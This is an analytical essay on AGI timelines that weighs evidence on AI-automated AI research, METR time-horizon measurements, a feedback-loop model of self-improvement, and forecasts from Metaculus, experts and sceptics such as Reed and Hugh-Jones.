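The first premise is mostly true. An AI researcher changes a program, trains a model and looks at the results, without waiting for cells to grow. But somebody has to build the computers and supply them with electricity. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went on experiments and 10% on final training runs. If experiments use up the available computing power, better ideas alone can't make the research much faster, just as in biology. Local opposition can also limit the supply of computing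 power. According to the same paper, it led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

### Results that software can score

The second premise holds for some AI research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, describes a test in which Claude is given a program that trains a small model and has to make it run as fast as possible. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times as fast. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview was making it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

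Claude also did well on the more open problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. Two researchers spent about a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. A team of Claude agents closed 97%, working a combined 800 hours, perhaps ten times the researchers' total. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

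The psychologist and data scientist Herbert Roitblat thinks people do most of the work through this kind of help. In *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (2025), he argues that AI succeeds at well-structured problems, which have a clear test for success and a known set of possible steps, and that people do the hard part by putting problems into this form.

He contrasts them with insight problems, such as the mutilated chessboard. The problem is whether 31 dominoes, each the size of two squares, can cover the 62 squares left when two opposite corners are cut off a chessboard. A computer could try one arrangement after another without any sign that it was getting closer to the answer. But each domino must cover one black square and one red one, and the two missing corners are the same colour. That leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other, so the dominoes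 can't cover the board.

Even allowing for their errors, OpenAI's mathematics manuscripts of October 2026 suggest that Roitblat went too far in concluding that current models could not solve an insight problem unless someone had already published the answer. But mathematics has proof checkers, which can confirm an insight. In AI research, a promising idea may fail at first because of a bug or because the experiment was too small, so a low score doesn't always mean the idea was bad.

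### What companies report

To measure how much of its AI research Claude does, Anthropic uses a scale developed by the research institute Epoch AI, which has also rated the automation of more than sixty separate research tasks. The scale runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, where AI works with no person involved. At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, but did none of the work fully autonomously.

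Anthropic's own models made these ratings, using Slack messages and other internal records, so the figure is not an independent measurement. A modest improvement in Claude could also have raised the figure sharply if a lot of work was just short of the "leads" level in February. Despite the rise, Anthropic has reported no sustained doubling of its pace of progress.

OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had built an "automated research intern". It uses the term for a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that people still had to intervene in over half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

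Staff surveys give more dramatic results. In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 members of its research teams how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would have without AI, and the median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, reviewed an earlier Anthropic report and judged its staff survey weak evidence, partly because people are bad at answering such questions. In METR's own 2025 experiment, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them about 20% faster.

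Even an accurate answer of four would not mean AI was improving four times as fast, because researchers may have to wait for computers to run their code.

### When agents choose the experiments

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), a team led by Princeton researchers, tested whether coding and reasoning are enough for research that has not been set up as a scored task. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model that works with tables is given unfamiliar data. The team gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and computers for experiments. The researchers who wrote the two papers then graded the results as if they were reviewing for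 a conference.

The agents did all the engineering. They repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Kirgis and colleagues had asked 11 researchers for predictions, and 9 of them had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix.

The authors rejected both papers, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. The agents began with sensible ideas, close to the authors' own, but dropped them after small, weak tests. One agent planned to explore for about 42 hours but settled on a method after 5. The other tried a few signals that didn't work and concluded that no such signal existed, which its reviewer called "a huge leap". That agent finished with 59% of its model budget unspent.

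The agents could also ask AI reviewers for comments, and their own reviewing program rejected every draft. It found many of the faults that the human experts later found, such as hand-picked examples, but listed them among lots of minor complaints. The agents responded by adding caveats when they should have started again.

This is the best direct evidence against the third premise, though two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approaches. NeurIPS rejects about three-quarters of submissions, and the original researchers worked for months, while the agents had six days. But it is hard to blame the low scores on the deadline, because the agents left so much of their budget unused. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol, the model failed in much the same ways. Stronger models have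 come out since, and nobody appears to have published the same test on them.

Kirgis and colleagues also point out that we don't know how much progress in AI depends on open-ended research of this kind. If most of that progress comes from improving known measures step by step, agents could speed it up a great deal even if they couldn't write a good paper.

### Research taste

AI researchers call the missing ability "research taste", the judgement of which problems matter, which results to trust and when to abandon an approach. It is largely tacit knowledge. Experienced researchers can often tell that an idea won't work before they can say why, and students learn this by working alongside them and by pursuing bad ideas of their own for months. In Collins's terms, part of this knowledge is collective, because what counts as an original contribution depends on what researchers in the field already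 know and care about.

AI research needs no body and takes place almost entirely on computers, but it requires research taste, so the dispute about tacit knowledge applies to it too. If machines can't acquire taste without years of experience, automating AI research can't avoid the need for experience.

There are signs that developers can train models to judge what to do next in research. Anthropic picked 129 moments from records of its researchers working with Claude, all of them moments when the researcher had taken an unhelpful direction. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had made the better choice. It rated the model's choice better 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% of the time for Mythos Preview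 in April 2026.

These figures don't show that Claude has better taste than Anthropic's researchers, because Anthropic deliberately chose moments when the researchers had done badly. The improvement between models is more informative. But choosing the next step in an afternoon's work is much easier to learn than choosing a research programme, because a company's records contain thousands of examples of afternoon's work and very few completed programmes.

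Taste is also hard to score. NeurIPS has twice sent the same papers to two separate committees, and the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A model trained on such decisions would learn a lot of noise. AI reviewers could score papers more cheaply, and they correctly rejected the agents' papers in the Princeton experiment. But a reviewer that rejects everything would have done equally well, so the experiment doesn't show whether AI reviewers can recognise good work.

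Anthropic suggests that AI systems may acquire taste fairly suddenly, as they did the ability to explain jokes. It adds that taste may not matter much, because major new ideas arrive years apart and most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. That may well be true of the next few years, but it gives less support to the fourth premise, because building a system that learns a nurse's skills quickly might require one of those major new ideas.

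### The supply of real problems

Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, accepts that AI may soon automate AI research but denies that this would quickly produce superintelligence in other fields. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. His argument goes like this:

1. Nobody gets good at most things without practice.
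2. AI companies lack the data that their models would need to practise most things.
3. Learning more from each example doesn't help when there are no examples.
4. Simulations can't supply them.
5. AI systems must therefore go out and work in the economy, which is slow and expensive.

To support the second step, Reed distinguishes records of a task from writing about it. Computer code on the internet is the product of programming, but most of what people write about running a company is description or advice. Training a model on that writing is like training AlphaZero on chess commentary without showing it any games. Reed asks how good AI would be at coding if the internet had never existed, and thinks most other jobs are in that position now.

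Reed gives two reasons for doubting simulations. One is that researchers shut in a data centre can't check whether a simulated skill is real. He reports that human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a test of fixing software. The other reason, which comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek, is that what customers want becomes known only when they choose between real products, so the information doesn't exist for a simulator to copy before anyone offers the product. Reed compares the isolated system to himself at home, planning a twelve-hour board game in detail. His plans fail within minutes of playing against other people.

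Reed's first step is too strong a claim about current models. They succeeded at unfamiliar text games after a few rounds, which suggests that they transferred something they had learned elsewhere. Transfer from programming to wards would be much harder, but we can't rule it out on the grounds that models learn only what they practise.

This also weakens Reed's reply to the most obvious objection, that automated researchers could invent a better method of continual learning and leave the practice until later. He doubts that they could judge such a method without a varied set of real problems to test it on, which he says evolution had. But people learn to deal with hospitals, software and company accounts, none of which were among evolution's problems, so a learning method can work far outside the conditions that produced it. Researchers can also test a method in invented, unfamiliar worlds,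 as ARIA did with its false laws of nature. Reed could fairly answer that our ancestors had to cope with real weather and real rivals, which are richer than any test world so far.

These replies don't refute Reed's point about customers, but it applies to people as well. An experienced shopkeeper who opens a shop in a new town has to find out what will sell there. A machine that found out as quickly as she did would be doing all that AGI requires. Reed's argument is therefore strongest against the idea that a machine could be superhuman at everything before it has worked outside the data centre. He doesn't deny that superintelligence is possible, and if thousands of copies can learn in thousands of workplaces at once, the slow process of learning on the job may not last very long.

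### How strong the feedback loop is

Cunningham and colleagues ask a narrower question, which is whether AI research can keep speeding up without any growth in staff or computing power. They call this self-sustaining acceleration, and in their model it requires:

$$r \times p \times k > 1$$

- $r$ is the return to research, meaning how fast efficiency grows compared with research effort. (Efficiency is higher when a model needs less computing to reach a given level of ability.) Both have roughly tripled each year, so $r$ is about 1.
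- $p$ is the proportional increase in research productivity when AI gains one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.
- $k$ is the number of points gained when efficiency grows by a factor of about 2.7. Past models suggest about 6.5.

The product measures how much of each improvement comes back as faster research, after allowing for new ideas becoming harder to find. If it is below 1, progress will gradually slow unless companies keep adding people and computers. With these figures, $p$ has to be more than 1/6.5, or about 15% per point, for the product to exceed 1.

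To estimate the actual value, Cunningham and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assumed that AI gave researchers little or no benefit at the start and used the staff estimate of a fourfold gain without adjusting it. Since $4^{1/16}$ is about 1.09, each point corresponded to a gain of about 9%, which makes the product roughly 0.6. A gain of 15% per point would have required about a ninefold gain overall.

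The fourfold figure is probably too high, so the true product is probably even lower. But 9% is an average, and Cunningham and colleagues think the value has been rising. If productivity had doubled over the last four points, each of those points would have been worth 19%, which is above the threshold. The general speed of progress doesn't settle the matter either. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) finds, in a similar model, that progress can be rapid without feeding on itself, and can start to feed on itself before anyone sees it speed up.

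The formula includes only the abilities that are useful for AI research, not skills such as nursing or management, so those abilities could accelerate on their own. Cunningham and colleagues consider this more likely in the near term than an acceleration in everything. They expect the acceleration where results are easy to check, such as in mathematics and software, and much slower progress in messier work. In that case, the first three premises could be true, or nearly true, while the fourth remained false for years.

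They also describe how the fourth could come true. A system working only to raise its benchmark scores might discover a far more efficient method of continual learning. Copies of that system could then use the method to learn nursing on the wards, much as trainees do. They would still need access to patients, and robots or human colleagues to do the lifting.

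## What each view implies for when AGI arrives

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, predicted that people would one day date the creation of AGI to "about this time", Live Science reported. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects an intelligence explosion in 2027. AI experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute in spring 2026 gave a median date of 2050. They all disagree about how fast AI is improving, but also about what a machine still needs and what counts as AGI.

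The table compares five views of what a machine needs. It names the people closest to each view, since hardly anyone holds one in its pure form.

| View | What must still be built | What sets the pace | Who holds it | Dates they give | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test-type ability suffices | Little, beyond more reliable models | Computing power for training | Brockman | About September 2026 | Models that pass every test but can't take over ordinary office jobs |
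| Narrow research ability suffices | AI that can choose research directions as well as carry them out | Computing power for experiments | Kokotajlo | AI that outdoes human AI researchers in 2027 | AI does nearly all AI research, but new models improve only at coding and mathematics |
| Learning on the job is needed | A good method of continual learning | Access to workplaces, and how much a system learns from each example | Patel | 2032 | Models with fixed settings and good notes match staff who have years in the job |
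| A body is needed | Robots with reliable hands and a sense of touch | Collecting physical data | Brooks | Not before 2048 | A system with no bodily experience judges a wet trench on camera as well as a foreman |
| Some tacit knowledge is out of reach | Nothing that anybody knows how to build | Unknown | Denning; Collins, more cautiously | Possibly never | A machine that has only listened to physicists judges new papers as they do |

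In his June 2025 essay, Patel gave even odds that by 2032 AI would be able to learn any office job as easily as a person. Brooks's 2018 forecast was for a robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog, which is a much lower bar than AGI.

The last three views don't automatically lead to late dates, since a simulated body, for example, might be enough.

### How a time horizon becomes a date

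Most forecasts of AGI before 2030 lean on one measurement. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), a paper by METR researchers, introduced the time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. METR first pays experienced professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then runs a model on each task six times and fits a curve to the results:

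$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $t$ is the time a person needs for the task, $h$ is the model's 50% time horizon, and $\beta$ sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When $t$ equals $h$, the chance of success is one half.

The horizon measures how difficult a task is, and the model usually finishes much faster than a person. The model's chance of success also varies among tasks of the same length, so it isn't 50% on every task at the horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

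A model's horizon is much shorter when a job demands high reliability. If $\beta$ is 1 and a model's 50% horizon is 8 hours, its 80% horizon is 2 hours and its 99% horizon is about 5 minutes. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more tasks, but a hospital would care more about the 99% horizon than the 50% one.

The original paper found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR (2026) recalculated the horizons of 14 models on a larger set of tasks and found a doubling time of 196 days for the whole period and 89 days since 2024. Later that year, METR released a harder set of tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that, in the new results, GPT-6 Astra's horizon is about a working week and the doubling time is 3.6 months.

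To turn this into a date, a forecaster picks a target horizon $H$ and calculates how long a horizon of $h$ with doubling time $d$ will take to reach it:

$$\text{time needed} = d \times \log_2 \frac{H}{h}$$

Going from a 40-hour week to a 2,000-hour working year takes about 5.6 doublings. If each doubling takes 3.6 months, starting from Astra's release, a model would reach a working year in about May 2028. At the older rate of one doubling every seven months, it would get there around the end of 2029.

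Forecasters who use the formula still have to choose which horizon amounts to AGI. One may choose a month because few office tasks last longer, while another may choose several years because that is how long it takes to learn to run a hospital ward. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* criticized readers in 2025 for taking METR's graph as confirmation that AGI was less than five years away, when the study contained little about AGI.

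The trend could also level off. METR found that steady doubling fitted the results up to March 2025 much better than a straight line did. But growth that eventually levels off looks almost the same in its early stages, so past results can't show where growth would stop.

### Why values above 16 hours are unreliable

Measuring a model's limit requires tasks that it fails, and METR had too few of these for its best models. The tasks behind its original estimates mostly took people eight hours or less. METR acknowledged in its progress report for February 2026 that the best models could by then do nearly all of the enlarged set too. When a model fails only a handful of tasks, those failures determine the task length at which its estimated success rate falls to 50%, and one badly designed task can change that length by many hours.

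The uncertainty in METR's estimates became large. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a plausible range of 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its graph and noted that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had.

The November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), added much longer tasks. METR estimated how long people would need for these, which is less reliable than timing them. The estimate of a working week for Astra is therefore probably better founded than a similar figure would have been in May, but it shouldn't be read as a timed measurement.

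### Whether the tasks sample tacit knowledge

METR's tasks require some tacit knowledge. A programmer with years of debugging experience knows where to look first and often can't explain why, and a model that finishes an eight-hour debugging task must have something equivalent.

METR's tasks leave out local knowledge almost entirely. METR writes them so that someone can start with no background, but says that real work usually draws on earlier conversations, tacit knowledge and familiarity with existing code. It therefore compares the model with a new employee or a freelancer. A bug that takes a newcomer eight hours might take the person who wrote the program twenty minutes.

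In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin lists other differences that METR has acknowledged. In METR's tasks, software marks all the answers, no other people or programs are involved, resources are rarely tight, and a mistake seldom ruins the whole attempt. He concludes that we can learn almost nothing from the graph about whether AI will replace office workers. That goes too far, because a model that couldn't do self-contained tasks would certainly fail at messier ones. But he is right that the horizon in hours doesn't transfer directly from self-contained tasks to messier ones.

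A time horizon measured in one subject doesn't carry over to others either. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found that horizons for operating a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning, though they were growing at a similar rate. Tesla's driving software was improving much more slowly, with its horizon doubling about every 20 months.

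Two AI companies have released figures for real work. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and the share of four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35%. This puts the 50% horizon at OpenAI at a little under three hours, while Astra's horizon on METR's tasks is around 40 hours. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared 80% horizons and found larger gaps, with benchmark horizons 33 times as long as those for real work at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google.

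A factor of 33 to 41 is a little over five doublings, so at 3.6 months per doubling, real work would be only about a year and a half behind the benchmarks. Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is widening, because the horizon on OpenAI's real tasks grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts predicted. But the horizon must have more than doubled in the seven months from March to October, because October's agents did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks than March's agents had done on tasks half as long.

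METR's November update also included tasks that depend on judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. These results fit the Princeton experiment, in which agents did all the engineering for two research papers but chose poor directions. Neither the update nor the experiment shows how fast judgement is improving, which a forecaster would most want to know.

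### The forecasts of late 2026

On 5 November 2026, METR published a report on Anthropic that led several forecasters to predict earlier dates for AGI. Four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks at the company with access to its internal test scores. The main finding, as Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (recursive self-improvement), was that by October Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, at least on tasks that are easy to score. The plausible range was 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI in research.

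This was the first detailed outside evidence that AI was speeding up the development of AI, but outsiders can't check it. Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure from the public version, saying it could help competitors. A doubled pace also doesn't show that the acceleration can sustain itself.

Kokotajlo responded that the intelligence explosion "will be happening in 2027 after all", as quoted in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Ajeya Cotra of METR said that some of the evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year. But even among people who worry about such risks, Mother Jones found that most expected the extreme ones in a few years, not a few months.

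In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz discusses how the AI Futures Project, Patel and others have moved their forecasts earlier. The AI Futures Project now sees at least an even chance of AI that can fully automate AI research in 2027. Mowshowitz puts the chance a little under 50%, but would be surprised if nothing close existed by the end of 2028. He also asks why METR's report changed anybody's mind, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying much the same about themselves for months. His complaint is reasonable, because a forecast that moves by years after one report was probably not well supported beforehand and may still not be.

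### How definitions move the date

Metaculus, a website that pools forecasts from the public, has two questions about AGI. One asks about the first "weakly general" system and the other about the first "general" one. In late July 2026, the median dates were August 2028 and October 2032. Both questions require a single system that can do everything on a list:

| | "Weakly general" | "General" |
|---|---|---|
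| Conversation | Pass for human in a text-only chat, to the standard of a contest called the Loebner Silver Prize | Pass for human for two hours, with text, images and audio, while the judges try to expose it |
| Knowledge and reasoning | 90% on a hard version of the Winograd schemas; a top-quarter score in the mathematics part of the SAT, an American school exam | At least 75% in every subject of a large multiple-choice test, and 90% on average |
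| Other mental skill | Explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | 90% on programming problems of the kind used in job interviews |
| Physical skill | None | Assemble a model car from instructions |

In the robotic task, a system with suitable arms and hands must assemble a "circa-2021 Ferrari 312 T4 1:8 scale automobile model", or something equivalent. The weaker list includes only tasks that are "easily completable by a typical college-educated human". The stronger list requires only that at least some people can do each task, according to Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, which copies the Metaculus question.

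Some of the four-year gap between the dates must therefore come from the longer and more hostile conversation test, rather than from the time that forecasters allow for robotics. Different people also answered the two questions.

The median forecast for the weaker question, Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), was April 2027 in August 2025, October 2027 by the end of October 2025, and August 2028 nine months later. It slipped by 16 months in less than a year, even though the models improved enormously. The most likely explanation is that forecasters doubt anybody will organise the required test, since the Loebner contest has not run since 2019. Over part of the same period, the date for the stronger question moved slightly earlier, from April 2033 in late February 2026 (Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question*) to October 2032 in July.

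Neither question requires a system to learn a job. A system could talk like a person, pass the exams and build the car, yet still be unable to run a hospital ward after six months of working there. Patel could therefore expect both questions to resolve long before AGI as he defines it arrives.

The Forecasting Research Institute used a much stricter definition in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), where AGI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The experts' median date of 2050 also assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, to which they gave a median probability of 80%. The chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore roughly 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, and the median date without that assumption is later than 2050. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events, gave 2047 on the same assumption.

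This definition does not require robots, yet its forecast date is about 18 years later than the date for the Metaculus question with the model car. Part of the difference must come from requiring AI to beat a very good professional in *every* such occupation, and part may come from who made the forecasts. The institute has noted that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

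### The case for long timelines

Four arguments support dates for AGI well after 2030. One is that the hardest tasks limit what AI can do for the economy. The journalist Arjun Ramani and the AI researcher Zhengdong Wang made this argument in 2023 in The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve*, and the idea goes back to the economist William Baumol. For example, an economy might spend half its effort on writing essays and half on constructing buildings, and need both in fixed proportions. By Amdahl's law, making writing 100 times as fast would not quite double the economy's output.

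Ramani and Wang think there are many bottlenecks, such as construction, robotics, tacit knowledge and regulation. AI might have to learn tacit knowledge by doing the work, and they find it hard to imagine anyone allowing that where mistakes could do serious harm, as in teaching a child to swim.

The calculation is correct, but it is about economic growth, and AGI could exist for years before anybody let it build houses or teach swimming. The calculation also describes partial automation, whereas a machine that matched people at every cognitive task would leave only the physical bottlenecks. The obstacles may not be independent either. If there are five and each has a 50% chance of being overcome by 2035, the chance of overcoming all five is about 3% if they are unrelated, but close to 50% if one good method of continual learning would remove them all. Some of Ramani and Wang's examples have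 also held up better than others. They quoted a claim that engineers had "comprehensively failed" to make AI drivers, but Waymo now has thousands of driverless cars, though these arrived years late.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor attribute most of the delay in AI's effects to slow adoption. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between advances in AI methods, the development of useful products, and the spread of those products through the economy. Factories took about 40 years to gain much from electricity because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work around it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to take decades too, especially where errors are dangerous.

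That is plausible for hospitals, but it is weak evidence about when a laboratory will first have a system that could do the work. It affects the date of AGI only if developers need widespread use to find out what their systems get wrong, roughly as Reed argued about practice in the economy. AI research is also an exception to slow adoption. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October 2026, at the prices customers pay, 62% more than in September. If narrow research ability is enough for AGI, slow adoption elsewhere won't delay it much.

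In 2025, Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, drew on Moravec's paradox to forecast when AI could take over all remote work, and his median estimate was about 2045. He argued that if the skills evolution has refined for longest are the hardest to automate, jobs are further from automation than they look. For example, people notice the unusual reasoning in an economist's work because economists differ in it, but overlook the perception, common sense and steady pursuit of a goal that all economists share.

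The best reply to Erdil is that time horizons measure something close to steady pursuit of a goal, and this ability has improved fast. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes in 2025, so Astra's horizon of a working week is more than 20 times as long. Erdil could answer that METR's tasks come with a clear goal, while an economist often has to find one. The evidence against him on physical work is weak. Ars Technica's *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability* (2026) reported the robotics company Generalist's claim that its GEN-1 system is 99% reliable on jobs such as folding boxes. That is the company's own figure, and folding boxes is very different from turning a patient in bed.

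The last argument is that machines will have to collect tacit knowledge one job at a time. The economist David Hugh-Jones makes it in *Training AI will take longer than you think* (Wyclif's Dust, 2025). He thinks that neural networks can probably do anything people can, but that each job needs its own practice. A model trains on text about plumbing in the same way as text about insurance, but learning to be a good plumber is nothing like learning to assess insurance risks. Nobody knows whether a lawyer's unspoken skills would help a machine become a doctor, or whether a town planner trained in Leeds would be much use in Bristol. People don't transfer such skills easily, so he expects "a slow grind".

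Hugh-Jones separates "cognitive AGI", which reasons and learns as well as a person, from "economic AGI", which can do every job as well as a person. This distinction explains a lot of the disagreement about when AGI will arrive, because cognitive AGI could come many years before economic AGI. A person with no medical training is still generally intelligent, so a machine that needed the usual training for each new job would already meet many definitions of AGI.

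AI could also learn many jobs at the same time. If each of 1,000 occupations took two years to learn, 1,000 copies of an AI could learn them all in two years, provided that employers gave them access. Hugh-Jones's argument is therefore a good reason to expect AGI to arrive unevenly, with programmers affected long before ward managers, but a weaker reason to expect it to arrive late.

### Combining the views

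Nobody has to choose one view and accept its date. A forecaster can give each view a probability, estimate the chance of AGI by some year if that view is right, and add up the results. The numbers in this illustration are invented:

| What AGI needs | Probability of the view | Chance of AGI by 2030 if it is right | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test-type or research ability only | 30% | 70% | 21% |
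| Learning on the job | 40% | 30% | 12% |
| A body, or tacit knowledge that is very hard to acquire | 30% | 10% | 3% |
| Total | 100% | | 36% |

Suppose the forecaster then reads about Astra's results on unfamiliar games and changes the three probabilities to 50%, 30% and 20%. This large change of mind about what intelligence requires raises the forecast by only ten points, to 46% (35% + 9% + 2%).

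News about engineering can matter just as much. If the forecaster learns of a promising method of continual learning and raises the chance in the second row from 30% to 60%, while the other numbers keep their original values, the total becomes 48%. The forecaster would still believe as firmly as before that AGI has to learn on the job.
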